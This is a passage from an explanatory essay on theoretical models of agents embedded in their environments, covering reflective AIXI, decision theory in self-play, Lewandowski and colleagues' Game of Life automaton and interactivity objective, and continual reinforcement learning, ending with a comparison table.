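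These predictions are sure to become accurate if the mixture contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it assigns every history at least some fixed fraction of that history's probability in the true universe. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. If we add the agent's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, which may change its best policy to one that isn't among them. We can add that policy too, but the same thing may happen again.

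Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem by extending the oracle approach used for reflective AIXI. They also prove that an alternative exists, a universal predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Both constructions are for ideal agents, so they show that consistent self-prediction is possible but not how to train a network to do it.

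Another oddity of this model is that the truth about the universe depends on the agent's initial beliefs, whereas Alexei's video game is the same whatever he believes about it. With different beliefs, the agent would follow a different policy, and that policy is part of the universe it is trying to predict.

An agent with beliefs about universes can also learn about others from its own choices. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting is better by at least 1 in either case. But an agent that knows the copy runs the same program expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The joint learner in the Copy and Habit example also treated its actions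 as evidence, but in that case doing so misled it.

An agent that chooses this way follows *evidential decision theory*: it takes the action that would be the best news about the world, whether or not the action causes the good result. An agent that follows *causal decision theory*, which counts only what an action brings about, defects against the copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it allows this sort of cooperation. The choice affects what an agent can learn from a reward, since a reward that follows an action may confirm what kind of universe the agent is in even if the action didn't cause the reward.

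### When the ordinary model comes back

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) put the agent's internal state in the environment and then ask when we can ignore that fact. One of their example environments is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer, so an agent could run on a finite patch of the grid.

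They describe such an agent as an automaton with input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ. If x is the content of the input cells and θ that of the internal cells, two functions describe what the automaton does:

- output: y = π(x, θ)
- next internal state: θ′ = u(x, θ)

Lewandowski and colleagues compare the internal state to a network's parameters, the update function u to a learning rule, and the output function π to a policy. The weight update therefore results from the environment's own rules acting on one patch of the grid.

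Their Proposition 2 gives a condition under which the automaton faces a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent that sees only part of the state. The condition is that, for some k, the cells outside Θ that can affect Θ within k steps of the environment are exactly the input cells. The automaton then acts in this process as a policy with a memory.

In the Game of Life, this means the inputs must surround the agent's internals. A patch of 10 × 10 internal cells has 44 cells around it that can affect it in one step. If the agent needs ten steps of the environment to make one decision, a ring of 800 cells can affect the patch in that time.

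The proposition gives a sufficient condition and doesn't cover cases where that condition fails, but we can infer how it might fail. Suppose the modeller counts only the cells on the left of the patch as inputs, and a moving pattern arrives from the right and flips a cell that stores part of θ. The next internal state then depends on something besides x and θ, so u no longer describes how the agent changes. A virus or a power surge could do the same to a real computer.

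The agent could also cause such a change indirectly. When Everitt and colleagues' robot patches its own code, the patch reaches its memory through a cable. If the cable isn't among the robot's inputs, the condition fails.

A modeller can restore the condition by counting the cable, or the cells on the right of the patch, as inputs. The ordinary model then applies again, but its terms have changed meaning. An "observation" may now be an event that wipes the agent's memory, and the "learning rule" u includes that damage, so u describes some changes that most people would not call learning.

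The ordinary model can describe an agent that chooses its own updates. When the lever learner reads a prediction error and decides whether to change θ, the new θ still depends only on what the learner received and its previous internal state. We can include the gate that makes this decision, and even the gate's own weight, in u. The condition fails when something changes the weights by a route that the model leaves out.

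### Prediction errors without a reward

Lewandowski and colleagues' automaton doesn't need a reward. They propose a different objective, *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past behaviour helps to predict it. The exact definition uses the length of the shortest program that could produce the behaviour. Because this length is generally impossible to compute, they estimate interactivity from temporal-difference errors:

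interactivity ≈ sum of (squared error without further learning − squared error with learning)

The update raised the lever learner's prediction for A from 0.5 to 0.75. When A returned 1 again, the squared error was 0.0625 instead of 0.25, so the update reduced the error by 0.1875.

An agent that seeks interactivity learns to choose actions after which a frozen predictor makes large errors but one that keeps learning makes small ones. The policy gets credit for what the predictor will learn. This credit is calculated by following each action's effect through the predictor's later updates.

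In one experiment, an agent observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. It had to keep producing actions that a linear predictor could learn to predict but hadn't yet learned. A deep network with standard nonlinear units failed to keep this up, and its actions showed no predictable structure. A deep network with only linear units succeeded by producing a slowly changing wave. Making the linear network deeper helped a lot, but making it wider helped only slightly.

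Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse on this objective than one that continues. This is true almost by definition, because interactivity measures the difference that learning makes. If the predictor stops changing, the two errors in the formula are equal and the score is zero. By contrast, an agent choosing between two levers with fixed rewards loses nothing if it stops learning once it always pulls the better one.

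### Keeping the boundary as an approximation

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan argue that the field should give up two habits: modelling environments carefully while saying little about agents, and treating learning as the search for a solution instead of as continual adaptation. They are also wary of the idea that maximising a reward signal can express every goal. Lewandowski and colleagues present their model as a departure from these dogmas.

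The first complaint is the most relevant to weight updates. An ordinary decision process doesn't describe the agent's internals, so it can't represent whether a rule, the agent or a virus changed a weight. Miles's model can, because it includes the agents.

The second complaint doesn't require an embedded agent. In 2023 Abel and colleagues formally defined continual reinforcement learning as a problem in which the best agents never stop learning. Their framework keeps the usual exchange of actions and observations, and treats a learning agent as if it were searching through a set of basic behaviours. A continual learner never settles on any of them.

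Suppose the basic behaviours for the levers that occasionally swap payoffs are "always pull A" and "always pull B". A good agent keeps switching between them, so it is a continual learner. If we add "change levers after five failures in a row" to the set, an agent that follows this rule settles on one behaviour immediately and no longer counts as a continual learner. Whether an agent is a continual learner therefore depends on what the modeller includes, as does whether a weight update changes the agent.

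The dualistic model is worth keeping where it fits. Results such as Williams's theorem assume that the policy and update rule work as stated. Miles stopped short of a fully embedded model so that existing algorithms and methods of analysis would still apply. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that Hutter's original decision to treat actions as given was justified, because it is hard to prove anything about joint AIXI.

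The dualistic model is exact under the condition in Proposition 2, and it may remain a good approximation when outside events rarely change the weights. Suppose an outside event changes θ with probability 0.001 at each step. The chance that no such event occurs in ten steps is 99%, so the ordinary formula describes a short experiment well. Over 1,000 steps the chance falls to 37%, so the formula could be inaccurate for a long run.

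A low average rate is less reassuring if the agent's own actions affect it. The soap on Miles's grid is harmless until the agent steps on it, and a policy that reinforcement has made very successful might lead the agent across it. To compare the route across the soap with the route around it, the agent needs a model in which its actions can change its weights.

The models that put the agent in its environment give these answers:

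| Model | Where are the agent's internals? | What can change them? | Is reward a separate signal? | Can we define reinforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Ring, space-time embedding | In the environment's memory | Anything the environment computes | Only if the modeller labels part of the memory as reward | Only once the modeller has labelled the agent, its actions and its reward |
| Miles | In a list of agents that the environment can read and rewrite | The brain, and then the environment | Yes, through a channel that nothing can alter | Yes, by comparing the effects of different payments |
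| Wyeth and Hutter, joint AIXI | Nowhere in the environment; the model specifies only beliefs and a policy | Actions and percepts change its beliefs; nothing changes its policy | No, it is part of each percept | Only as a pattern across histories |
| Meulemans and colleagues | In the universe, though the model tracks only actions and percepts | Bayes' rule, applied to actions and percepts | No, it is part of each percept | Only as a pattern across histories |
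| Lewandowski and colleagues | In a finite patch of the environment | The environment's rules, acting on the patch and its surroundings | Optional; it can be one of the inputs | Yes, if reward is an input and the update makes rewarded actions more likely |
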